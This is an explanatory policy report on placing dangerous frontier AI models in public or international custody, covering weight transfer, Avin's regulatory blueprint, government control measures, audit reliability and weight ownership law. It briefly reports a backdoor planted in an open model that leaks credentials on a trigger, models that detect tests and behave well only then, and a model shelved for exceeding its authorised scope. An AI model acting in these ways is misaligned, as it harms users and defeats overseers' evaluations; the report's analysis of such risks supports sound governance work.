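# Public or International Custody of Dangerous AI Models

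## What does it mean to take an AI model into public custody?

Public custody of an AI model means that a public body, rather than the company that trained the model (the developer), holds the model's weights and decides who may use them. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. The public body could be a national agency or laboratory, or a consortium that several states, sometimes with companies, jointly own, fund and govern. Proposals for public custody concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, particularly those that an audit by someone other than the developer finds too dangerous to leave in private hands.

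Some proposals go beyond custody and transfer ownership of the model. The public body acquires the developer's legal rights in it, and the developer loses the right to keep or use it. This is still much narrower than nationalisation, in which the state takes over the whole company. It also raises a practical problem that taking over the company doesn't, because the developer could keep a copy of the model file.

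### What there is to hand over

A frontier model consists of weights and the code that runs them, and it needs computing power to run. CBS News explains in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that the weights are billions of numerical parameters, adjusted during training, that represent the model's knowledge. To answer a question, the code turns the text into numbers, multiplies them by the weights through a long series of layers, and calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of text. It selects one fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The code is much smaller than the weights, and much of it is standard. The computing power comes from specialised chips, and the weights have to fit in the chips' own fast memory while the model runs.

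Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters, each stored in one byte. (This is an illustration, since developers of closed models mostly don't publish their parameter counts.) The file is then 1 terabyte, about what an ordinary external hard drive holds. A network link that carries 10 gigabits a second moves those 8 trillion bits in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes. Two bytes per parameter, another common format, would double the file size and the transfer time, and half a byte would halve them. Running the model is harder than moving it. If each chip has 100 gigabytes of memory, the parameters alone fill ten chips, and serving users takes more memory.

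With a closed model such as Anthropic's Claude, the weights stay on servers the developer controls, so the developer can monitor users and cut them off. CBS News describes a 2026 case in which Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, banned their accounts and reported them. Nobody has this control over an open-weight model, which anyone may download. The Manhattan Institute points out in *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* that any company with servers can host such a model and sell access to it, and Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the developer has lost control once the weights are out. A public custodian would take over the developer's power to monitor users and cut them off. Custody therefore only makes sense for a model whose weights are still closed,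 because a government that seized a published model would only get another copy of weights that anyone can download.

In May 2025, an OpenAI representative arrived with armed security at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, carrying the weights of o3, a frontier model, in locked metal briefcases. *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026) describes the delivery in a passage quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. In August 2025, the laboratory announced that o3 was running on a classified network on Venado, a supercomputer with 2,560 NVIDIA Grace Hopper chips (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* had described the planned deployment as a shared resource for researchers at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia.

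So a public laboratory holds and runs the weights of what was then a frontier model, on a network that the public cannot reach. But OpenAI brought a copy, and neither the laboratory nor Keating's quoted account suggests that the company gave up its own. The laboratory's announcement does not name an owner for the installed copy. This arrangement is fine for a research tool, but it would accomplish nothing for a model declared too dangerous for its developer to keep, because the developer would still have it.

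To transfer a model into public custody, the developer gives the public body the weights, which it needs to run the model, and then deletes all of its own copies. A transfer without deletion is arguably worse than no transfer, because two organizations would then hold the dangerous model instead of one, and a thief would have two sets of servers to target.

Delivery is the easier act to check, but testing a model's behaviour can't establish that the right file was delivered. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA advise businesses to verify where a model came from before examining how it behaves. They recommend cryptographic signing, which confirms that the file received matches the file its publisher released. The security firm ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented chip to hide a backdoor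 in Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then ran the model inside a coding tool. When it met its trigger, the model handed over a project's credentials, and the researchers thought almost none of an ordinary company's defences would notice. A public body that received weights from an unwilling developer would have the same worry. Because the developer could sign the wrong file, a signature would help only if somebody trustworthy had recorded the model's fingerprint earlier, for example at the audit.

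A matching signature proves that a file is present and unaltered, but no comparable check proves that every other copy has been deleted. Inspectors would have to look for backups, intermediate versions that the developer saved during training, copies at the cloud companies that serve the model to customers, and altered or compressed versions, which are different files but much the same model. An order to hand over "the model" would have to specify which of these it covers. Governments have had far less success controlling exports of software and data than exports of physical goods, according to Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*. Deletion also leaves the developer's researchers, data and training methods in place.

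### Avin's blueprint

The clearest statement of the proposal is the flow chart in Shahar Avin's *AI Regulation*, which he calls a high-level blueprint for domestic regulation of civilian advanced AI models. It starts when a developer wants to train a model and ends years later, when the developer loses its exclusive hold on the model. The chart is undated, but the latest works it cites are from July 2023, which suggests that Avin drew it that year or soon after.

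The scheme begins before any training. If the developer is on a sanctions list, the company that rents out the computing power refuses the job. Otherwise, the rules depend on the risks expected from the model's likely capabilities. Low-risk models leave the scheme and fall under ordinary law. Training a very-high-risk model is a serious crime. A developer needs permission to train a high-risk model, the category between these two, either through a licence from a national regulator or through a recognised form of peer review. Once it has permission, the developer assesses the risks itself, an auditor reviews the assessment, and the regulator gets a report.

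Training then starts with a minimal version of the model, which the developer submits to third-party evaluation and logs with the regulator. If the model behaves in an unexpected and risky way, development stops, the developer reports to the regulator and publishes an alert (Avin has cybersecurity warnings in mind), and research into what went wrong is funded. Otherwise, the developer trains successively larger versions up to its target size, with outside evaluation along the way. It then trains the model for particular uses, with an external audit of the training plan, and stops again if the specialised model shows perverse behaviour.

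Before release, experts try to provoke harmful behaviour from the model, and members of the public see demonstrations and give their view of its benefits and risks. Only a model whose benefits outweigh its risks is released, gradually at first, through a channel such as a monitored online interface. The developer then has what Avin calls an exclusivity period "of some years", during which it watches for misuse, handles incidents, pays outsiders to find flaws and prepares for liability if its negligence causes harm. Avin took the idea from drug patents, which give a company some years alone on the market before generic copies are allowed, and he says the idea is new to frontier AI regulation.

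At the end of that period, a third party audits the model again, and it repeats the audit at regular intervals. Each audit assesses whether the model is dangerous, given experience with it and its current social and technical surroundings. If it is not dangerous, the developer or someone else releases it as open source. If it is, ownership passes to a national body or an international consortium "for safe operation".

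Under Avin's proposal, the developer loses exclusive control of its model whether or not the model is dangerous, because a harmless model goes to everyone and a dangerous one goes to the state or a group of states. Avin lists the concentration of power in developers among the threats he wants to address, alongside dangerous behaviour that nobody expected, misuse by known or poorly resourced bad actors, and the social disruption that a surprise release could cause. The transfer is thus partly a safety measure and partly a limit on how long a company may keep a powerful model to itself, and someone could accept either purpose without the other.

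The two branches also differ in that only custody can be reversed, and repeated audits don't fix this. A public body can publish a model that it has held for five years and come to regard as harmless, but nobody can recall a published model. If the third audit contradicted the second, a consortium would take title to something already on hard drives around the world. In the dangerous branch, "safe operation" implies that the new owner keeps running the model, and the chart has no branch in which the owner destroys it. The chart also omits what the developer would be paid and the step in which the developer deletes its copies, which a transfer depends on. A handover that waits for years after release may also come too late.

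Avin lists four threats that the blueprint does not currently address: the use of models for national security, malicious use by unknown actors with large resources, deceptive alignment that emerges without warning between one training step and the next, and conflict between states that fear falling behind. A deceptively aligned model behaves well under evaluation while pursuing some other aim, which would defeat a scheme built on evaluations at every stage. The omissions about states bear most directly on the transfer. The blueprint is for civilian models, yet its last step gives the most dangerous of them to governments, and it does not cover what governments do with models for their own security. A rival state might well see "safe operation" by a national body as an arms programme.

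The chart also lists fifteen prerequisites for all this to work. Avin marks six as in progress, including a supply of auditors and expert testers, and nine as "Not Started", including national bodies or international consortia ready to take ownership of dangerous models and operate them. Those labels reflect Avin's view when he drew the chart. Since then, governments have gained a good deal of influence over frontier models, mostly by routes that the chart doesn't show.

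### Degrees of public control

Between leaving a developer alone and taking it over, there are several intermediate arrangements. The table runs from the lightest to the heaviest.

| Degree | What the public body gets | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Release rules | A say in when the developer offers a model, and to whom | The weights, the profits and all other decisions |
| Contracts | Use of the model on agreed terms | The weights, as a rule, and the freedom to turn the terms down |
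| Board seats | A vote, or sometimes a veto, on company decisions | The weights and daily management |
| Shareholdings | Part of the profits, with votes if the shares carry them | The weights and daily management |
| Custody of one model | The weights, and the decision who uses them | Perhaps legal title, and its other models |
| Ownership of one model | All legal rights in the model | Its staff, know-how and other models |
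| Nationalisation | The company | Nothing |

The United States has moved furthest on release rules, and its government now has a lot of control over models whose weights it does not own. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that lets developers voluntarily submit their most powerful models for government review up to 30 days before release. Trump had dropped an earlier version with a 90-day window after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks called to object, according to Buntz (2026) in *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*. Six weeks after the order, the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. By October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions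 About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, was calling the arrangement a de facto licensing system and noting that the administration had not published its framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

Contracts have proved a less precise means of control. In July 2025, four American AI companies signed agreements with the Defense Department worth up to $200 million each. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* describes what happened when one of them, Anthropic, asked for exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the defence secretary moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. In June, the Commerce Department reportedly put export controls on two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and lifted them 18 days later. Anthropic sued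 over the government's measures. One court permanently blocked a key designation, while an appeals court upheld another that lets the Defense Department remove Anthropic's products from its systems. The episode shows that control by contract has limits for both sides. The government could punish a developer that refused its terms, but the developer could still refuse, partly win in court, and keep its weights throughout.

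Board seats and shareholdings often come together, but they do different things. Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would combine them. It would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on the largest AI firms. According to *America's New AI and Quantum Tech Strategy*, the government would use its voting shares and equal representation on the boards to stop decisions that could harm citizens. A golden share is a special share with a veto attached. It carries fewer formal powers but may give a government more control in practice. The federal government got one in the steelmaker U.S. Steel in 2025. Kim notes in *Why we need a TVA for AI* that some advocates want the same for AI companies, so that a government could block a decision that threatens public safety. An ordinary stake may carry no such power. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming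 to an End?*, Kalash (2026) imagines small non-voting holdings whose returns go into a public fund. On those terms, a government that owned 5% of a developer would profit from a dangerous model but have no vote on its release.

Control and ownership are therefore separate, and increasing one needn't increase the other. This is the main idea behind soft nationalisation, in which the state gains control over a company through contracts, rules, board seats or shareholdings without taking it over. Kalash argues that nationalisation usually begins this way and that, by this standard, it has already begun in AI. One argument for expecting it to stay soft is that the American government has fairly specific aims for frontier AI, namely good cyber defences, an edge in weapons, and keeping the technology from China. It can achieve most of these through rules and contracts. Taking over the developers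 would add little control and cause a great deal of trouble, because some of them are parts of companies worth trillions of dollars that use the models throughout the rest of their business, and their shareholders would fight. On this view, a government would add measures as its worries grew and keep a full takeover as a last resort.

Critics think this view treats AI as a normal technology. They argue that if senior officials came to believe a model could decide the country's fate, or escape anyone's control, the government would find a way round the price and the lawsuits, and the result would be nationalisation or something indistinguishable from it. The usual reply is that governments don't change their minds that fast, and will try lighter measures in the years it takes. The two sides disagree about how frightened governments will become, and how quickly. Both can agree that it will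 become harder to tell regulating a developer from running it.

Neither side says much about taking a single model, which does not fit neatly into their argument. The usual objection to nationalisation, that the companies are too large and too entangled with the economy, is weaker against taking one model than against taking, say, Google. Every measure in the table short of custody leaves the weights with the developer. A ban on release, for example, does not stop the developer's staff from running the model or a thief from stealing it. Custody transfers the weights to a public body, while ownership ends the developer's claim to get the model back or keep a copy. A public body can have custody without ownership, as a warehouse does, or own a model that stays on the developer's machines under contract. It would presumably want both for a model dangerous enough to justify any of this.

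### The position in December 2026

News searches in December 2026 found no government or consortium that had taken legal ownership of a frontier model. This does not prove that none has, particularly where classified networks are involved. The closest case found is Los Alamos, a public laboratory that holds a copy of a model.

Governments have instead been buying stakes in companies. The U.S. government had acquired stakes in 41 during Trump's second term, according to a Cato Institute count cited in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The article names chipmakers such as Intel, in which the government holds about 10%, along with U.S. Steel and several companies that mine minerals or make magnets from them, but no frontier AI developer. In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly discussed offering the government 5% of the company, but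 Mint's *'Maybe I should do it'* still described this as a proposal in November. At the time, Trump was also publicly considering a government stake in Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers depend on, but he had not decided.

Some proposals, such as Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), call for full nationalisation, but of companies rather than individual models. Altman has said that building human-level AI might have been better as a government project, though he also called nationalisation unlikely on the current course, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. The Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027, say that the pace of AI development demands action, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026). A Cato analyst told CBS News that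 he expects them to look into the equity stakes the government already has.

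## When should a model be taken over rather than restricted or deleted?

When a model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can restrict who uses it, keep it unreleased, or delete it, or a public body can take it over. By late 2026, developers and the US government had tried restriction and non-release, but the transfer in Avin's blueprint was still only a proposal.

### What each option keeps and risks

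Restricting access keeps most of a model's value. The people with the best reasons to use it, such as those who fix security flaws, can still do so, and the developer can still watch what they do. OpenAI restricted access to GPT-5.6 in June 2026. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the company had planned an open launch but, at the government's request, started with a small group of partners known to the government. The administration cleared a broad launch 12 days later. Under restriction, though, the weights stay where thieves would look for them, and somebody has to choose the users. Without public rules, the think tank points out, an administration could give the Republican National Committee early access before an election and deny it to the Democratic National Committee.

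The public can't misuse an unreleased model, and the developer can release it later if safeguards improve. But the developer's staff can still run it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation notes in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that models used only inside a company can reach dangerous capability thresholds before the public has access. A developer could also use the model to build a more powerful successor. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model for this, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

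Deleting every copy of a model ends the risk of theft, but researchers can then no longer study why it was dangerous or use it to prepare for similar models from other developers. Deletion may also not delay a replacement for long, since the developer keeps its data and methods.

Taking over a model keeps it in use and removes it from a developer that might misuse or lose it. But it also gives thieves a new target and a government a dangerous tool. A developer that expects to have any model it reports as dangerous taken away also has a reason to report less.

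So transfer is the best option only under fairly narrow conditions. The model must have uses worth keeping, because otherwise deletion is simpler. The developer must also be unable or unwilling to hold it safely, because otherwise restriction does much the same job at less cost. (The public body has to be better at holding the model than the developer, too, which nobody should take for granted.)

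The choice also depends on the kind of danger the model poses. Restricting access deals with misuse by members of the public. Taking the model over helps when a foreign intelligence service could steal the weights from the developer, or when the developer's executives ignore orders. It helps much less when the model tends to evade control, because a public laboratory that runs the model takes on the same problem.

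Developers may already fall short on security. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, calls it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is stealing weights from American companies, which would give it fuller access to frontier models than the US government has. This is a suspicion rather than a documented theft. He proposes a law requiring companies to fix the problem before they train more powerful models. Like a transfer, an order to improve security keeps the model in use, but it is far less disruptive, so transfer would rarely come first. A government would have a better case for transfer once a developer had failed to comply with such an order or had run out of money to pay its security staff.

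### Who decides that a model is dangerous

Developers mostly write their own capability thresholds, the points at which a particular ability would pose a severe risk and call for new protections. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies, all of which include such thresholds.

In September 2026, *Path to Astra* named GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, which is above High. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. OpenAI therefore responded to its most serious cybersecurity designation to date by restricting access. It was stricter with GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved that model's planned October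 release because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

These judgements can be close. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed the company's CB-2 threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

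In each of these cases the developer made the judgement, under a policy that it wrote and can rewrite. An outsider who thinks the developer got it wrong has no formal way to appeal. Developers also profit from releasing models, although the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that they don't always put profit first.

The US government's criteria are harder to describe because its review framework is still unpublished. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the government finalised the framework in August 2026. In October, Conner added that outsiders could not tell whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments, which would matter a good deal to an international consortium. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the details are classified and that most of the developers'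 staff lack clearances.

The review is officially voluntary, and the June executive order states that it authorises no mandatory licensing. Just Security, an online law journal, argued that the administration could not lawfully create a permit system without a statute, and that courts would quickly stop any attempt. Ten days after the order came the export controls on Mythos and Fable. Brennan Center (2026) describes them as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but in effect they removed the models from public access altogether. OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 followed two weeks later. FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded that the voluntary programme was really an involuntary system of pre-approval. OpenAI did what the government asked, so it never tested Just Security's prediction about the courts.

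Some people who want the government to have this power dislike how officials have used it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of licensing, arbitrary and after the fact, but notes that Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases. A developer can sue, but it is hard to show that officials misapplied a standard nobody outside government has seen. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override whenever the executive restricts a model.

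### Triggers in the current proposals

The table compares the triggers in seven American proposals. The details of every proposal except ARI's blueprint come from Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* and TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

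| Proposal | Trigger | Who acts | Heaviest measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | The model has not met federal safety criteria | Energy Department | No deployment |
| American AI Security Act | Any covered model nearing release | National Security Agency (NSA) | Release waits until the developer follows the agency's recommendations |
| FRONTIER Act | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Commerce Secretary | Suspension of development, release or internal use |
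| AI Kill Switch Act | The system causes certain catastrophic incidents | Homeland Security Secretary | Shutdown |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to over 50 people | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Block on release or use |
| ARI's blueprint | Present or imminent severe harm | Senior officials, then a court | Halt or recall |
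| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | The model meets a legal definition of superintelligence | A new federal department | Permanent ban, with break-up of companies and prison for executives |

None of these measures would give the government a model's weights. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, sponsored by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, makes the break-up of a company a penalty for breaking the law, but a break-up does not in itself put a model in public custody.

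The triggers differ most in timing. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the order to shut down comes after a catastrophe, when a thief or the model itself might already have copied the weights elsewhere. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft let the government act on a forecast. Even with Anthropic's specific figures, someone has to predict a billion dollars of damage before it happens, and Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed so far has reached that level.

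They also differ in what happens if the government is slow. The American AI Security Act gives the NSA 30 days for its review, with a possible 30-day extension, and lets the developer release the model if the government misses the deadline. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) has a similar rule. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for federal approval of frontier models, recounts that US drug law also began with a short deadline. The 1938 law gave the Food and Drug Administration 60 days to refuse an unsafe drug, and Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster.

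OpenAI's plan is the weakest on what happens after a bad test result. A federal evaluator would test the most capable models before release and recommend changes, but it could not block a release, and the developer would make the final decision. thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* quotes one reaction that the plan leaves unclear what should happen if a model looks too dangerous to deploy.

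ARI's blueprint sets out the developer's right to challenge a decision most clearly. An emergency order takes effect at once but lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it. The court needs substantial evidence of severe harm to do so, and the losing side can appeal. Under Anthropic's draft, an order takes effect only after a judge agrees to it.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) borrows more from the regulation of nuclear materials and pathogens. Federal agencies would publish a scale of hazard levels within six months, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and set the safeguards each level requires. Federal examiners would work inside the leading developers, with full access to facilities and models, and check those safeguards during development. Companies that supply AI for high-risk military and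 intelligence work could face civil liability if they knowingly concealed serious risks.

The framework doesn't set a level at which a company may no longer hold a model, though a scale like this is an obvious place to do so. The framework calls for examiners to "identify and address" risks, but gives them no explicit power to halt a model, let alone take it over.

All of these proposals face a president who opposes binding rules. Wiblin counts 56 Democratic seats in the next Senate and at least 250 in the House, while overriding a veto takes 67 and 290 votes.

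### How far to trust an audit

In Avin's blueprint, an audit triggers the transfer. Other plans also rely heavily on audits. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes one that would require independent auditors to verify a developer's safeguards before release. How much a government should do in response to an audit depends on how often the audit is wrong, and even a good audit can be wrong surprisingly often when few models are dangerous.

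Suppose an auditor examines 1,000 models, of which 50 (5%) are dangerous. (All the numbers are invented.) The audit catches 90% of the dangerous models, so it flags 45 and misses 5. It also wrongly flags 95 (10%) of the 950 safe models. Of the 140 flagged models, only 45, about 32%, are dangerous.

In general, let p be the share of models that are dangerous, c the share of those that the audit catches, and f the share of safe models that it flags by mistake. The share of flagged models that are dangerous is then

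pc / (pc + (1 − p)f).

Cutting the false alarm rate from 10% to 1% would raise the share of flagged models that are actually dangerous from 32% to 83%, while catching every dangerous model would raise it only to 34%. An auditor whose findings cause developers to lose their models should therefore worry a lot about false alarms.

A 32% chance that a flagged model is dangerous may well be enough to justify a temporary restriction, since the government can lift it once further tests clear the model. But if every flag led to a transfer, the government would take about two safe models for each dangerous one. If a second audit with the same error rates checked the flagged models, 81% of those flagged again would be dangerous, though the two audits together would miss 19% of the dangerous models. Both figures assume that the auditors make independent mistakes, which is optimistic if they use similar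 tests.

The opposite mistake, clearing a dangerous model, is worse under Avin's scheme because a clean audit leads to publication. Suppose a public body holds a dangerous model, audits it once a year, and publishes it after the first clean result. If each audit independently catches the danger 90% of the time, the chance that at least one of five misses it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Repeated audits make a transfer easier to reverse, but each audit is another chance to clear a dangerous model by mistake. Requiring several clean audits in a row before publication would help.

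Nobody knows how often AI audits give the wrong result. *Certified Safe*, which models AI certification on aircraft certification, lists creating reliable experiments among the major obstacles. Aviation regulators find out whether their tests work because American airlines operate over ten million flights a year, but AI auditors have no comparable record to learn from.

Choosing which models to audit also introduces errors. ARI would cover developers that train a model with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and spend at least $100 million a year on training. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* calls such a computing threshold "a screen, not a definition of risk". Developers can stay just under it, more efficient methods produce more capable models with the same computing power, and cheap further training can change what a model does without crossing the threshold.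 ARI accepts much of this and wants the regulator to revise the threshold regularly.

An audit will miss more dangerous models if some can tell when they are being tested. Test scenarios often contain clues, such as invented company names or unrealistically convenient opportunities to misbehave. A model that notices them may behave well in the test and differently in ordinary use. If half of the 50 dangerous models always recognized the test and behaved well in it, the audit would catch 22 or 23 instead of 45. The share of dangerous models among those it cleared would rise from about 0.6% to about 3%.

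An auditor would learn much less from a clean test result than from an alarming one. Regulators would need evidence from outside the test, such as incident reports, logs of real use and whistleblowers. Even that evidence may become harder to interpret. Nat Purser, whose research institute wants audits for all frontier developers, told AP that as models get more powerful, it is getting harder to understand why they do what they do.

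### Why an audit after some years comes too late

Avin's audit for transfer comes at the end of an exclusivity period of "some years". The best model loses its lead much sooner than that. On September 7, 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index with 53 points. By September 29, Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead with 58, a week after its launch. Even if the lead changed hands only four times a year, a three-year-old model would have had a dozen successors at the top.

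This undermines the audit as a trigger for transfer. A model is likely to add the most danger while it is new and nobody else has anything like it, and throughout that time its developer has sole control of it. Three years later, an auditor who considers the model in its current surroundings, as Avin proposes, may find that it adds little to what everyone already has. Transfers would then be rare and would involve old models.

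A late audit can still be useful because it can draw on years of incidents that a test before release can't, and because some dangers don't fade with age. A model that can guide someone through making a pathogen can still do so after better models appear. The audit is therefore a reasonably good way to decide whether to publish an old model, which is the other purpose Avin gives it. The earlier evaluations in his chart can stop a project, but they never lead to transfer.

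A trigger for transfer would have to work much faster, and governments can act quickly when they are worried. Anthropic published its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, and the Commerce Department imposed its controls three days later, on June 12. But a decision made that quickly is based on limited evidence, and an audit that is wrong about two of every three models it flags is a poor basis for taking a developer's property.

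Freezing the model first and deciding on transfer later could reconcile speed with accuracy. An order like ARI's could halt the model's use within hours, and a second audit and a court could then consider whether the developer should keep it. This would suit cases where the developer was using or selling its model recklessly, but it would do little against theft, because the weights would stay on the developer's servers until the court ruled.

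## Who owns a model's weights under present law?

No one holds a single title to a set of weights under American, British or EU law, so a court deciding whether a developer should keep its model would first have to establish which rights the developer holds. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, matches the code in an AI system to copyright, eligible methods to patents and the weights to trade secrets. A developer controls its weights mostly by keeping them secret, and a transfer has to recreate that control for the new holder.

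### Copyright, databases and patents

US copyright law protects only works with a human author. The US Copyright Office applies this rule to AI-generated material and, according to a guide on Mondaq, denies protection to most of it. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tested the rule by naming his image-making machine as the sole author of a picture. The Office refused to register it, the courts upheld the refusal, and the Supreme Court declined to hear his case in March 2026 (Mills, 2026, *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*). The lower court's ruling therefore stands, but the Supreme Court has not endorsed it.

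The reasoning in Thaler's case, which was about a picture, carries over to weights fairly easily. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, argues that weights lack human authorship because a mathematical training process produces them. Engineers don't choose the value of any single weight, though a developer could answer that they chose the data, the architecture and the training settings. Training the same model twice from different random starting numbers produces two very different files that behave in much the same way, so it is hard to see the numbers as anybody's expression. The developer can still hold copyright in the code its staff wrote, which a public body would also need to run the model.

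British law might reach further, because section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 allows copyright in a work that a computer generates without a human author. The copyright lasts 50 years and belongs to whoever made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". A developer plainly makes the arrangements for training, but it would also have to persuade a court that a file of numbers is a literary work. That is possible, since the Act treats tables, compilations and computer programs as literary works. Originality is the bigger obstacle, because British courts now require an author's own intellectual creation, and a work that by definition has no human author can hardly show one. The government consulted in December 2024 on abolishing the rule. A British public body should take an assignment of any such copyright in case it exists, but would be unwise to rely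 on it.

The EU has a separate 15-year right for databases, which covers systematically arranged collections of independent items that users can look up individually. Sousa e Silva (2024), in *Are AI models' weights protected databases?*, finds it hard to say whether weights are arranged this way. A simple search can find a particular value in a parameter file, but the number means nothing to a human reader. In favour of treating weights as a database, he cites a case in which the EU's Court of Justice accepted that a topographical map can be one. Dreyfus' *How to protect an AI trained model* (2026) takes the firmer view that a trained model isn't a database.

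The database right is a poor fit for two other reasons. It rewards investment in collecting existing data, whereas training creates the weights, and the Court of Justice held in a 2004 case about horse-racing fixtures that money spent on creating data doesn't count. The right is also limited to makers based in the EU, so an American developer generally couldn't claim it even if weights qualified.

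A patent gives its holder up to 20 years of exclusive rights over an invention in return for publishing how it works. A developer might patent a new method of training or running models, but the resulting file of weights is not itself an invention. Musser notes that an American patent application must define the invention specifically and can't claim an abstract idea, such as a description of a new algorithm. Much of the progress in AI comes from better data, more computing power and know-how, which are rarely a single definable invention.

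Even where a patent is available, a developer has good reasons not to seek one. Written Description (2025), a patent law blog, notes that the application may become public after 18 months and that infringements are hard to detect. A developer that suspected a rival of using its patented training method would have to find out what happened inside the rival's data centre. Patents still matter to a transfer, because a public body that receives the weights may need permission to use patented methods for running them, including methods owned by companies other than the developer.

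### Trade secrets

Trade secret law is a much better fit because it covers almost any kind of information and requires no registration. Mayer Brown (2025) lists weight values among the things trade secret law can protect. According to Mondaq's *Developing an IP Strategy for Protecting AI Assets and Outputs*, the information must have independent economic value because others don't generally know it and can't readily work it out, and the owner must take reasonable steps to keep it secret. The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive has nearly the same test. The information must be secret and have commercial value because it is secret, and whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

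The weights of a closed frontier model should pass both tests easily. Rivals would pay a great deal for them, and the developer restricts access to its servers and binds its staff and partners to confidentiality. A developer with very poor security might have trouble with the second test. Once somebody publishes the weights, the protection ends permanently, whereas a copyright or patent survives publication.

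Trade secret law protects a secret only against people who get or use it wrongfully. American statutes use the term "improper means", which includes theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and breach of a duty of secrecy, as Nolan and Fitzgerald explain in *Developing an IP Strategy for Protecting AI Assets and Outputs*. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act expressly allows reverse engineering and independent discovery. So if two companies somehow arrived at identical weights by separate training, each could hold its own secret and neither could stop the other from using the weights. The preamble to the EU directive likewise states that the directive creates no exclusive right to the information.

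American and European law also define the person who holds the secret differently. The American act calls this person the owner, meaning someone with rightful title to the secret or a licence in it. The EU directive calls them the holder, meaning someone who lawfully controls the secret. In the EU, a public body that lawfully took over the only copy of a model would therefore be in a strong position, since nobody else would control a copy. In the United States, one party can more easily have title while another has control. A developer that had deleted every copy could still claim title, and a company with a licence might count as an owner alongside it.

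In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets are private property under the constitutional clause that requires compensation for takings. But trade secret law would do little to stop a government that had legal power to take a model. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act does not prohibit otherwise lawful activity by federal and state bodies, and the EU's trade secrets directive treats acquiring a secret as lawful where other legislation requires or allows it.

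### Property in a file

Someone who buys a hard drive owns the physical object and can sue anyone who takes it, but the purchase doesn't give them rights in the information on it. A government that seized a developer's servers would get the chips and drives, and whatever practical access to the weights it could gain, but the developer would still own the trade secret.

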